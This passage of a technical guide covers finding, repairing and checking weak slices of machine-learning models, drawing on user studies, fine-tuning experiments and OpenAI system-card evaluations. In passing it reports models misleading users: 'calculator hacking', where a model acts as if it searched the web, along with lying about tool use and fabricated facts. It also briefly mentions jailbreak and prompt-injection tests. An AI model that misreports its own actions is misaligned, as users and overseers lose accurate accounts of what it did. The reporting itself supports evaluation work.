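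The refusal suggests that the metrics and sentences were not enough for these people to commit to an allocation in the time they had. They explained which sets they considered important, so the refusal doesn't show that they couldn't choose. It also doesn't show that numerical budgets are a bad idea, because the money was imaginary and they could refuse without consequence, whereas a team with a real budget has to divide it.

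The task may also have been hard because ratings and corrections serve different purposes. A team needs enough rated sentences from each set to measure error rates, but it needs corrected translations wherever they would most improve the model. Dividing 2,000 sentences equally among 100 topics would give 20 each. If translators found errors in five of the 20, the 95% interval for the true error rate would run from about 11% to 47%, which is too wide to rank most topics.

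A team could make the decision easier by spending the money in two stages. Translators might first rate 20 sentences from each of 25 promising sets, 500 in all, and then rate the other 1,500 from the five sets that look worst. With 300 new sentences from each of those five, the team could estimate an error rate of 25% to within about five percentage points. The first stage requires only a shortlist, which the participants seemed willing to provide.

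Translators did not score the sets that participants favoured, so we don't know whether those sets contained more errors than the ones they passed over or a random sample. The study also didn't compare Angler with another tool. All seven participants worked for the company that built Angler, on one language pair, and may have judged a colleague's tool more favourably than outsiders would. With so few people, the counts show that someone had a particular need, but not how common it is.

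### Seven needs

The table lists what the seven participants asked for or had to work around.

| Need | Evidence from the user study |
| --- | --- |
| Overall baselines | Two people wanted the average familiarity score for all logs, two the overall spread of ChrF for the language pair, and two the overall mix of topics. |
| Uncertainty intervals | Three allowed for noise when they read the averages, but Angler gave no intervals. |
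| Raw examples | Nobody relied on metrics alone, and reading exposed spam. |
| Side-by-side comparison | One engineer found it hard to compare sets. |
| Sorting on several criteria | Two wanted to combine criteria, for example to find large sets among those with the lowest ChrF. |
| Editing and creating sets | Five wanted to refine the unit tests, two to search all the data for a term, and one to load existing datasets. |
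| Descriptions that non-engineers can use | Two said that specific use cases made it easier to involve other teams. |

Baselines are a problem outside translation too. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Thirteen had trouble defining what to measure or what counted as good, including whether 40% was a good score. For a translation slice, a fair baseline is the same measure on other messages of similar length in the same language pair.

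Robertson and colleagues suggest calculating intervals by resampling. A program randomly draws as many sentences as the set contains, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It does this about a thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Suppose the health topic's average ChrF of 0.39 came from 25 training sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The interval would be roughly 0.31 to 0.47, so if the model's overall average were 0.45, the topic might not be below average.

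Other practitioners also want to see the evidence for themselves. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a trial at Westermo in which language models wrote reports on why overnight software tests had failed. Staff valued the relevant log entries even when they rejected the model's diagnosis, but found its detailed reasoning unnecessary or confusing. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed AI agents, of whom 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

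Reading is less informative for translation than this suggests. Angler's users could read the English messages and judge whether a topic mattered, but they could seldom tell whether the Spanish was right. Translating the output back into English may not solve this, since Carpuat and colleagues describe an experiment in which back-translations made users more confident in the translations they produced but did not improve the translations. Having a translator check a few sentences would be more useful.

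Ordinary multi-column sorting would not do what the two participants wanted. If a table is sorted by ChrF first and size second, size matters only when two sets have exactly the same ChrF, which almost never happens. A team can instead hide sets below a minimum size and sort the rest by ChrF, or combine ChrF and size into one score.

Teams that build on language models also need their own challenge sets. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five practitioners in Korean. Early users kept finding cases the developers had not anticipated, and the developers often stored their test examples informally. Those working on products for businesses prioritized tests for harmful or brand-damaging output because failure was costly.

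Lee and Kahng built a tool in which a user marks a bad answer and writes a short reason. The tool generates similar cases for the user to label and keeps them all in a growing test set. In a trial, 16 people produced larger and more varied test sets with the tool than with a simpler version. But generated cases don't show how often users send such requests, so a team with logs should look for real examples first.

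Plain descriptions help people agree, but people may agree on a measure for the wrong reasons. One team that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed chose a single accuracy score because coworkers could follow it without knowing how it worked. Another chose "groundedness", or whether the customer's documents support an answer, which product managers understood best and the team objected to least. For a translation slice, a description such as "parents asking about a child's fever" shows who an error might harm. An Angler participant said such descriptions also make it easier to order new data from outside suppliers.

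### What fairness teams found

Fairness researchers have studied similar choices, with slices defined by groups of people instead of topics. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at ten companies and surveyed another 267. They sought out teams whose products had received press coverage for bias, so the interviewees may have been unusually motivated.

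Their results support Apple's interviewees on two points. Teams often learned of serious problems from complaints, and 51% of survey respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that they found such problems only after releasing a system. Practitioners also struggled to tell one-off errors from systematic ones, and 62% of the respondents asked said that tools for finding more instances of a problem would be very or extremely useful. A manager of a translation product said that "a hundred examples" of a problem would make it much easier to get colleagues to accept and solve it. A challenge set is therefore useful for persuading colleagues as well as for measuring errors.

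Holstein and colleagues also describe developers who didn't know enough to recognize their system's errors, a problem that a better display cannot solve. Customers told an image-captioning team that its system misidentified celebrities from some countries. One developer could have checked pictures of Beyoncé, but nobody on the team knew what the missing Taiwanese celebrities looked like. English-speaking developers have the same problem with translations and need someone outside the team to judge them.

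For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three companies. Seven of the teams completed workshops in which they planned how to test a product on different groups. Participants had identified far more groups than they could test, and they discussed how to choose among them more than any other part of the workshops. They proposed four criteria: how severe the harm seemed, how easy it would be to collect data or fix the problem, how much bad publicity it might cause, and what customers or markets wanted.

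Some participants in both studies favoured large groups. In one study, a participant proposed multiplying the harm by the percentage of users affected. Madaio and colleagues object that this can favour large groups over smaller, more marginalised ones. The four Angler users who preferred larger sets could have made the same mistake, although a larger set also gives a more reliable estimate.

Starting with easy fixes and paying for complex ones can both be sensible if the team keeps the two budgets separate. Three of the seven fairness teams considered starting with whatever was easiest to fix, and one gave the example of British English, whose speakers are unlikely to get especially poor results. Two Angler users wanted to spend a translation budget on complex errors instead, and expected the team to handle simple errors without it.

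Publicity and market value did not come up in the published account of the Angler sessions, perhaps because nobody asked about them or because the participants were choosing among messages rather than customers. They could still influence a translation team's choices. One product manager told Madaio and colleagues that the company typically released features first in English for North America and reached some other languages years later.

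### Who judges the harm

In both studies, staff mostly had to guess how much an error would hurt someone. Many of the fairness teams had no regular way to ask the people affected. Developers can overestimate or underestimate the harm. One developer told van der Maden and colleagues about a test in which technical staff saw a bug but the user was delighted with the result. In another case, a young Black woman found a chatbot patronising, which the team had not noticed.

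The harm a translation error causes also depends on what the translation is for, which logs often don't record. Carpuat and colleagues distinguish between getting the gist of a foreign text, publishing a translation and holding a conversation. A wrong date may matter little to someone skimming the news, but a lot in a public notice about a vaccination clinic. Angler records which app sent a message, which offers a clue to the purpose. A team that needs more information can ask a sample of users what they were trying to do.

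Someone also has to settle disputes like the one about explicit content. Several fairness participants wanted their company to provide a list of groups that every team must consider. Madaio and colleagues suspect these participants may also have wanted the company to relieve them of responsibility for the choice. That could be another reason Angler's users gave no numbers, though the published account doesn't confirm it. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners from various fields across 23 countries, also reports a need for stakeholders to agree on definitions and measures.

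### From a result to a decision

Even a clear result may not lead to a decision. Of the 19 practitioners who spoke to van der Maden and colleagues, 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One had asked coworkers what they would do if the groundedness score was 0.5. The best answer was to watch for trends, and nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score.

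These teams had difficulty partly because they mostly used other companies' models. A poor answer could come from the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model or some combination. Apple's translation team trained its own model, so it could respond to a weak topic by adding data. A team like Apple's can probably act on a slice more easily than a team that builds on someone else's model, because the second team also needs to know which part of its system failed.

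This may explain why the two groups wanted different things from their metrics. Angler's users asked for more ways to examine the data, while some of the practitioners in the later interviews had cut their metrics to a few they could act on. A tool could serve both by showing a short list of measures first and letting users open the rest with a click.

Practitioners also want to know what a repair would take. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 66% of respondents said help estimating how much more data they needed would be very or extremely useful. One developer said that the team's first estimates were often wrong, and that each attempt could take two weeks to produce an answer.

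Van der Maden and colleagues recommend making results easier to act on by writing down, for each part of a system, its most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what the team could change. A translation team can do much the same for each slice before it pays for annotation. For example, it might agree that a named engineer will order more medical data if translators find errors in more than 15% of new messages about fever, and that otherwise the team will spend the money on the next slice on the list.

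## Repairing a slice and checking the repair

The most common repair for a weak slice is to add training data for it and retrain the model. An image-classification specialist at Apple told Robertson and colleagues that the answer was "pretty much always going to be more representative data". Other interviewees described repairs that are faster or better suited to a particular fault.

### Which repair fits

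| Repair | When it fits | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New annotated examples | The training data barely covers the slice, and its wording varies | Translators are expensive, and retraining takes time |
| Examples made from templates | The errors follow a pattern, as with dates and amounts | The model may learn only the template |
| Better labels | The slice's reference translations are wrong or inconsistent | Someone has to redo old work |
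| Removing bad training data | The model learned the error from its data | Coverage may get thinner |
| Block list or lookup table | A few outputs are unacceptable, or a few inputs are very common | It misses anything not on the list |
| Changed set of outputs | The model has no way to give the right answer | Software that uses the outputs may need changing too |
| Changed interface | The input is poor or ambiguous, and the user can improve it | It makes more work for the user |
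| Changed loss or architecture | More examples don't help | It can affect every other slice |

An engineer in the Angler study suggested templates, and the interviewees mentioned the rest. The other two columns are inferences from how each repair works.

The engineer's example was "I ate breakfast on Sunday". A program can swap in each of the other six days, so one checked translation yields seven training pairs. This works less well when the changed word affects the rest of the sentence. In Russian, for example, a noun takes a different form after 2 than after 5.

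Changing the set of outputs mostly suits classifiers. The app that put every picture of a hand into the same class might have needed a "none of these" class. One interviewee changed how users interact with an image classifier to control the conditions under which it receives pictures. For translation, an Angler participant imagined letting users choose how the product handles number formats.

A single slice can have several possible repairs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, tested how commercial and research systems translate numbers. Two commercial systems turned 9,756.001 miles into 9.756.001 in German, which reads as a number about a thousand times too large. The paper proposes four repairs but tests none of them:

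- Translate numbers separately, using rules.
- Add training examples with rare numerals and units.
- Split long numbers into single digits or groups of three before the model reads them, instead of into uneven fragments.
- Compare the numbers in every translation with those in the input.

Rules look best for German separators, which follow a fixed convention. More data may help with numbers written as words, which the systems got right only 71% of the time on average, probably because such numbers are rare in training data. The comparison is quick to add, but it only detects an error, so the product still has to retry or warn the user.

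New data also has to be correct. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small dataset) sharply reduced its performance when 10% of the examples were wrong. Careless translations could therefore do more harm than the original weakness.

### Patching first and retraining later

Robertson and colleagues found that practitioners might choose a faster repair when an error affects many users or is particularly offensive. Suppose an offensive translation appears 100 times a day. A block list would take a day to prepare and prevent 60% of cases, while retraining would take 30 days and prevent 90%. If the team only retrains, users see 3,000 offensive translations over those 30 days. If it adds the block list first, they see 100 on the first day and 40 on each of the next 29, or 1,260 in all, and the team can still retrain afterwards.

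Patches can have side effects, though, and can miss similar sentences. A block list would stop "You painted eggs" from becoming "Pintaste cojones". But if it also banned *huevos*, which is also slang for testicles, the product could no longer translate "eggs". A lookup table could supply the right Chinese for "The fever burns you out" but not fix "This fever is burning me out".

The usual quick patch for a chat assistant is a new instruction in the prompt. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested such changes on two small models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. Stronger instructions about output format helped both models extract data. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, the number of cases in which one model answered from documents with proper citations fell from 26 to 9. A program expanded a smaller handwritten set into these cases, so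 they provide less evidence than 30 independent ones. Still, the drop is large enough that a team should test a prompt patch as thoroughly as a retrained model.

### Finding out whether data will help

Before ordering thousands of translations, a team can fine-tune a copy of the model on a small part of the challenge set. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used this method to find out why challenge sets were hard. They tested each fine-tuned model on the rest of the challenge set and on the original test set. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another in the first five rows of the table, and to answer questions about a passage in the last row.

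| Challenge set | Effect on the challenge set | Effect on the original test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Gap nearly closed | Little change |
| "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Gap nearly closed | Little change |
| Spelling mistakes | Little change | Little change |
| First sentence padded with repeated phrases | Little change | Little change |
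| Reasoning about quantities | Gap closed | Substantial drop |
| Misleading sentence added to the passage | About 60% of gap closed | Drop |

On the first two sets, 100 examples were enough to close over 90% of the gap for one model. The training data had lacked such sentences, so more data was the right repair. Spelling mistakes seemed to need a different kind of repair, but the obvious choice did no better: a version of the model that also took individual letters as input.

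Models could close the gaps in the last two rows by learning shortcuts. Three simple rules could answer over 80% of the questions about quantities, so models could close that gap without learning any arithmetic. For example, when the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", the correct label was nearly always "neutral". In the other challenge set, the misleading sentence always came at the end of the passage, so a model could learn to ignore the last sentence.

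These models were much smaller than current ones, and a weakness that remains after training on 100 examples might still be fixed with 10,000. But the trial takes little effort, and a drop on the original test is a good reason to look for a shortcut in the new data.

### Targeted and untargeted data

Finding weaknesses is only worth the effort if data aimed at them helps more than the same amount of general data. Zeng and colleagues, who arranged test questions in a tree of skills, tested this on mathematics. They set 1,000 questions aside, then used the others to find nine weaknesses in Llama 3.1 8B. They used GPT-4o mini to write 128 training examples aimed at those weaknesses and, for comparison, another 128 about mathematics in general.

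The targeted examples raised accuracy on the reserved questions from 48.7% to 52.4%, about 2.5 times the gain from the general ones. In a similar test on data-science programming, targeted examples raised another model's accuracy from 29.2% to 36.9%. That model reached only 33.4% when the researchers built the tree a different way, so nearly half of the gain depended on how they grouped the questions.

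*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, run at Scale AI. Its method starts from lists of criteria for a good answer, such as identifying the right cash-flow item before calculating a ratio, and groups the criteria that a model often fails. Zeng and colleagues' method groups whole questions instead. The researchers fine-tuned four models on about 1,000 generated examples per method, then tested them on 13 separate benchmarks. The table shows average scores.

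| Subject and model | Untargeted data | Aimed at weak groups of questions | Aimed at failed criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance, Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Finance, Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Finance, Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Finance, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Law, Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Law, Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Law, Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
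| Law, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

Data aimed at failed criteria beat untargeted data in all eight rows, but by a point or less in three of them. Data aimed at groups of questions beat untargeted data in only five. The small differences mean little, because a second experiment in the same paper gives 50.4 instead of 53.0 for what appears to be the same method on law with Qwen3-4B. The paper gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether some of the training made them worse.

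Targeting probably helps, and more so when the diagnosis identifies what went wrong in the answer. For the fever slice, that would mean requesting examples of figurative language that the model translates literally, instead of more messages about illness.

The diagnosis should also be based on the failures of the model being repaired. *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) trained agents to operate desktop software and found that data based on a model's own failures helped it more than data based on another model's failures. Further rounds of data helped at first, but performance then fell, perhaps because the new tasks no longer matched the remaining weaknesses. None of these experiments involved translation.

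### What a repair can break

Gains on one slice can come with losses elsewhere, and an average can hide those losses. In the finance tests, criterion-targeted data gave Qwen3-8B the best average of the three methods. But the model scored 12.7 on questions about company filings, compared with 21.8 after untargeted training, and 36.5 on questions about tables and text, compared with 48.8.

Other work shows similar trade-offs:

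- *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned models on 100 to 300 altered examples about tables. They improved on the altered examples and got worse on the original test sets.
- *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) chose initial training data to resemble a single benchmark, which often lowered scores on others. Aiming at all the benchmarks together gave more balanced results.
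- *DataRx* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Untargeted training data can also make a model worse at some tasks. *LegendBench* (2026) tests how well models read chart legends. Training a model on random examples from the benchmark improved its performance on the benchmark's held-out questions but worsened it on another chart test. Training on the same amount of data aimed at diagnosed weaknesses improved performance on both.

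A common precaution is to mix general examples into the repair data. For *RedOne 2.0* (2025), a model for social networks, the developers had the previous version write eight answers to each general prompt and a judge model pick the best. They trained the new model on those answers along with the difficult tasks, which discourages it from drifting far from the old one. The choice of examples also matters. In *DataRx*, mixing in random safety examples gave inconsistent results, and prompts that the model had failed to refuse worked better than ones it already refused.

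To detect losses, a team should run both versions of the model on the same messages and count how many translations the new one breaks and how many it fixes. If it breaks 20 and fixes 8 in a slice of 500 test messages, the error rate has risen by 2.4 percentage points. If the repair had made no real difference, each changed message would be equally likely to go either way, and the new model would look at least this much worse about 2% of the time. With 30 such slices, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will look this bad by luck, so the team should retest any slice that does on new messages before abandoning the repair.

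### A repair that only looks successful

In Robertson and colleagues' fever scenario, the engineer retrains the model on the annotated messages and hopes to see higher ChrF and familiarity scores on the original challenge sets before she schedules the release. Both scores would probably rise even if the repair had failed, because the model has now trained on those messages and their reference translations.

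Splitting the messages into a training part and a test part doesn't always solve this. Suppose a team has 40 logged messages about fever, and a language model writes four rewordings of each, making 200 messages in total. Translators supply the correct Chinese. A program randomly assigns 100 messages to the training part and the rest to the test part. The team retrains the translation model and tests it, then collects 100 new messages from the following month, all from accounts that supplied none of the original 40.

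| Test messages | Old model's errors | Retrained model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 from the random split | 40 | 10 |
| 100 fresh | 40 | 37 |

The first row looks like an excellent repair. But the chance that all four relatives of a test message also landed in the test part is

99/199 × 98/198 × 97/197 × 96/196 ≈ 6%,

so about 94 of the 100 test messages have a near-copy in the training part. The model might have trained on "The fever burns you out" and then faced "This fever is burning me out". It learned the phrases in the 40 original messages and very little about other ways of describing a fever. On the fresh messages, the 95% interval for its error rate is 28–47%, nowhere near 10%.

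Word-matching software would not have caught these copies. One standard filter looks for shared runs of 13 words, and "The fever burns you out" has only five. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tried several developers' filters on training examples that restated benchmark programming problems. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of these examples.

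The team could have kept each message and its rewordings on the same side of the split, but even that may not be enough to show that a repair generalizes. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy on the other half, which had no rewritten versions in the training data, rose from 66% to 86–88%, but its accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%.

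The model seems to have learned something particular to MuSR. The evidence is weak, because the detective puzzles may have been too hard for the model, and random guessing would score about 24% on them. In a similar experiment on programming problems, training on rewritten versions also raised the score on a related benchmark, from 55% to 67%. But if one language model wrote most of the messages in a test set, there is the same risk that the model being trained learns something particular to that set, so a team needs fresh messages that people really sent.

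### Steps for checking a repair

1. Split the mined set before anyone starts the repair. Keep related messages together, as when testing the slice, and treat sentences from one template as related.
2. Use only the training part for the repair. This applies to block lists, lookup tables and prompts as well as training data.
3. Look for near-copies across the split. An embedding search can find the closest training examples for each test message. A person or language model then judges whether learning to translate one would be enough to translate the other. Remove the matches from the training part. Similarity scores alone are not enough, since even among the closest pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues checked, 15–40% were not true duplicates.
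4. Collect fresh messages that fit the slice's description, in numbers large enough to detect the smallest improvement worth having. Have both models translate them, and have translators score the results without knowing which model produced which. If the improvement is much smaller than on the test part, suspect leakage or a shortcut.
5. Rerun every other slice, the unit tests and the general test set. Read each newly broken translation that could cause serious harm, however good the totals look. Commey suggests keeping a set of 50 to 200 cases small enough to run on every change, which would catch large losses early.
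6. After release, have translators score a random sample of new messages from the slice every few weeks. Run the old model on the same messages for as long as it is available, because a fall in errors could also mean that people have started sending easier messages.

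## What a score on a mined challenge set says about real use

After a repair, a team usually wants to know how much less often users will run into the failure. The rise in the model's score on the challenge set doesn't measure this directly, because the set consists of cases chosen because they are hard.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI publishes scores on mined challenge sets called Production Benchmarks, or evaluations with Challenging Prompts. The conversations in them represent difficult cases from real use of its products. Like the mental health tests described earlier, they focus on the weaknesses of its existing models. OpenAI introduced them because its models already scored close to the maximum on an older set of tests, which left little room to measure progress.

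The table shows the results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (a safety report published with a model) for an August update to ChatGPT. Each score is the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent wrongdoing | 91.3 | 96.7 | 95.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 95.7 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
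| Extremism | 92.5 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Hate | 100 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| Self-harm | 84.4 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Gore | 60.4 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9 | 93.9 | 92.2 |

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol differed significantly from the June model only on gore and sexual content, where it did worse. The fall on extremism, which also looks worrying, probably amounts to just two more failed conversations than the June model had. Every published score in that category matches a whole number of conversations out of 53, so the set is probably that small.

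OpenAI repeatedly warns that error rates on these challenge sets do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy in 21% of its replies on the challenge set, while Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 0.063% in real ChatGPT traffic, about 330 times lower. The ratio was about 60 for sexual content and 1,200 for violence, so no single ratio can convert challenge scores into rates in real use.

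OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) therefore reported a second kind of test alongside the challenge sets. It estimated from a broadly representative sample of conversations that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. Both kinds of test measured the model alone, without the other safeguards OpenAI puts between it and users.

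A challenge set can also suggest a change that users may never notice. The August card includes a related test in which a program plays an adversarial user in long conversations about self-harm. Unacceptable replies rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI saw no increase when it tried the new model online. It was still investigating the discrepancy when it released the model. The simulated users may have behaved differently from real ones, or the online trial may have included too few such conversations to show a rise.

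### Why an unchanged model does better on a rerun

A language model's output is usually partly random, so a model can fail a prompt once and pass it the next time. Suppose a model fails each of a group of prompts on 30% of tries. The team runs every prompt once and keeps the ones it failed. The model's score on those prompts is 0% because of how they were selected, but if the team reruns the same model on them, it will pass about 70%. A new model that is no better would also pass about 70%, and a team that compared this with the original 0% would wrongly report a large improvement.

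Real prompts vary in difficulty. If *q* is the chance that the model fails a given prompt, and the team keeps prompts that failed once, the expected failure rate on a rerun is

average of *q*² / average of *q*,

with both averages taken over the original pool. Suppose the model fails 1,000 of the prompts on 90% of tries and another 9,000 on 10%. One run produces 900 failures from each group, and the unchanged model will pass half of those 1,800 prompts on a rerun. If the team keeps only prompts that fail twice in a row, it gets 900 in total, and the unchanged model will pass just 18% of them. The stricter rule gives a more stable set, but it drops most of the prompts that the model fails only occasionally.

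The simplest remedy is to run the old model again on the finished set and compare the new model with those results. This removes the effect of chance, but the prompts still come from the old model's weaknesses. Suppose two models each fail 50 of 1,000 prompts every time, and 25 of those failures are the same. On a set made from the old model's 50 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 50%, although they fail equally often overall. A team can avoid this by running both models on all 1,000 prompts and keeping every prompt that either one fails. Each model then fails 50 of the 75 prompts. This works only if reviewers look equally hard for both models' failures.

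OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar bias in a test of jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help. OpenAI told attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected the earlier models to do worse than Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which gives some evidence that Astra hadn't just learned to resist one attacker's style.

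Choosing prompts that older models failed doesn't always account for much of a newer model's gain. For the August update, OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of prompts: conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, fact-heavy conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. If the gain came mainly from this selection, it should have been larger on the flagged conversations.

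### When to renew or retire a set

A challenge set stops measuring progress once models pass nearly all of it. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism set that Williams and colleagues used for comparison, but in real traffic, extremist replies rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

A challenge set can become too easy to measure progress before the score reaches 100%. If the current model fails fewer than six prompts, the set can't show a significant improvement at the usual 5% level, however good the next model is. Suppose the current model fails five prompts, and the next one passes all five without failing any others. If the models were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur about 6% of the time. With six prompts, the figure is about 3%.

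A saturated set can still show that a new model has got worse, so a team should usually keep it as a cheap regression test and build a harder set to measure progress. OpenAI instead stopped using two tests of prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions, because recent models had saturated them. A team should retire examples that have leaked into the training data or whose labels its reviewers no longer accept.

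Renewing a set makes old and new scores hard to compare. OpenAI cautions that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest scores, because its policies, graders and data change. A team can preserve some continuity by numbering each version of a set and running at least one older model on the new version.

The new version of the set should include the newest model's failures as well as old ones that remain unsolved. GPT-5.1, for example, introduced a fault called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A set built only from GPT-5's failures would have had no examples of it.

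### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A deployment simulation avoids selecting prompts for difficulty. Williams and colleagues started with the 1.3 million shortened ChatGPT conversations described earlier. The method works as follows:

1. The new model writes the next reply to each shortened conversation, with settings and tools as close as possible to those in the released product.
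2. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
3. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the wording of the graders.
4. The graders label the replies. If they flag 20 of 100,000 for a certain fault, the forecast for that fault is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the results with the forecast.

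Eleven of the list's 20 categories were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were behaviours, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working in the background. For the main test, GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. The researchers then compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from the second and third weeks after its release. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

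The GPT-5.4 forecasts were not strictly made before release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April, so the results could not have influenced the forecasts.

Replaying only one reply leaves out how the user would respond to it, but in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. In translation, one reply is often the whole exchange, so the method should be easier to apply there.

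### How the forecasts compared with challenge sets

Williams and colleagues first checked whether each method could predict the direction of a change. Nine categories had both a challenge set and a simulation, so three model changes gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the challenge sets in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those without a challenge set, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

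Three of the challenge sets' six mistakes came from the saturated extremism set, which predicted no change each time. In the ten cases that didn't involve extremism, the simulation was right nine times and the challenge sets seven, so much of the simulation's lead came from one set that needed renewal. Neither method predicted smaller changes well. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenge sets in 9.

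Williams and colleagues compared each category's challenge scores with its rates in real traffic for three earlier models, fitted a line on a logarithmic scale, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's real rates from its challenge scores. The table shows the results, with all rates except the challenge scores given per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Failures on challenge set, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Forecast from challenge set | Forecast from simulation |
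| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 |
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 56.0 → 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 → 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 7.2 → 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
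| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.0 → 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The simulation was closer in six of the nine categories. GPT-5.4 passed the whole challenge set for non-violent wrongdoing, which suggested that the problem had almost disappeared, but the real rate fell by only about 14%.

The forecast for sexual content was wrong for a different reason. Among the three earlier models, those that failed more of the challenge set happened to produce less disallowed sexual content in traffic. GPT-5.4 scored worse on the challenge set, so the fitted line forecast a lower rate in traffic, but the rate rose. A line fitted to three models is a weak basis for a forecast, and a developer with data on more past models might do better.

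The simulation's advantage on rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues had also corrected an error in the challenge-set forecasts after seeing the real results, so they don't treat the advantage as confirmed. The correction made the challenge sets look better.

### Against a forecast of no change

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a harder baseline to beat, the assumption that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures they later counted. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

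| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 (the no-change forecast) | Forecast from simulation | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much more often the model would lie about its tools. But it predicted that fabricated facts would become much rarer, and they became slightly more common. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

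This makes the simulation more useful than its average suggests, because a developer can never get a warning from a forecast of no change. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. The result for fabricated facts is a good reason to keep other precautions against a fault even if the simulation predicts that the fault will become less common.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are hundreds of times as common as others, so even rough estimates of how common each one is will produce a high correlation.

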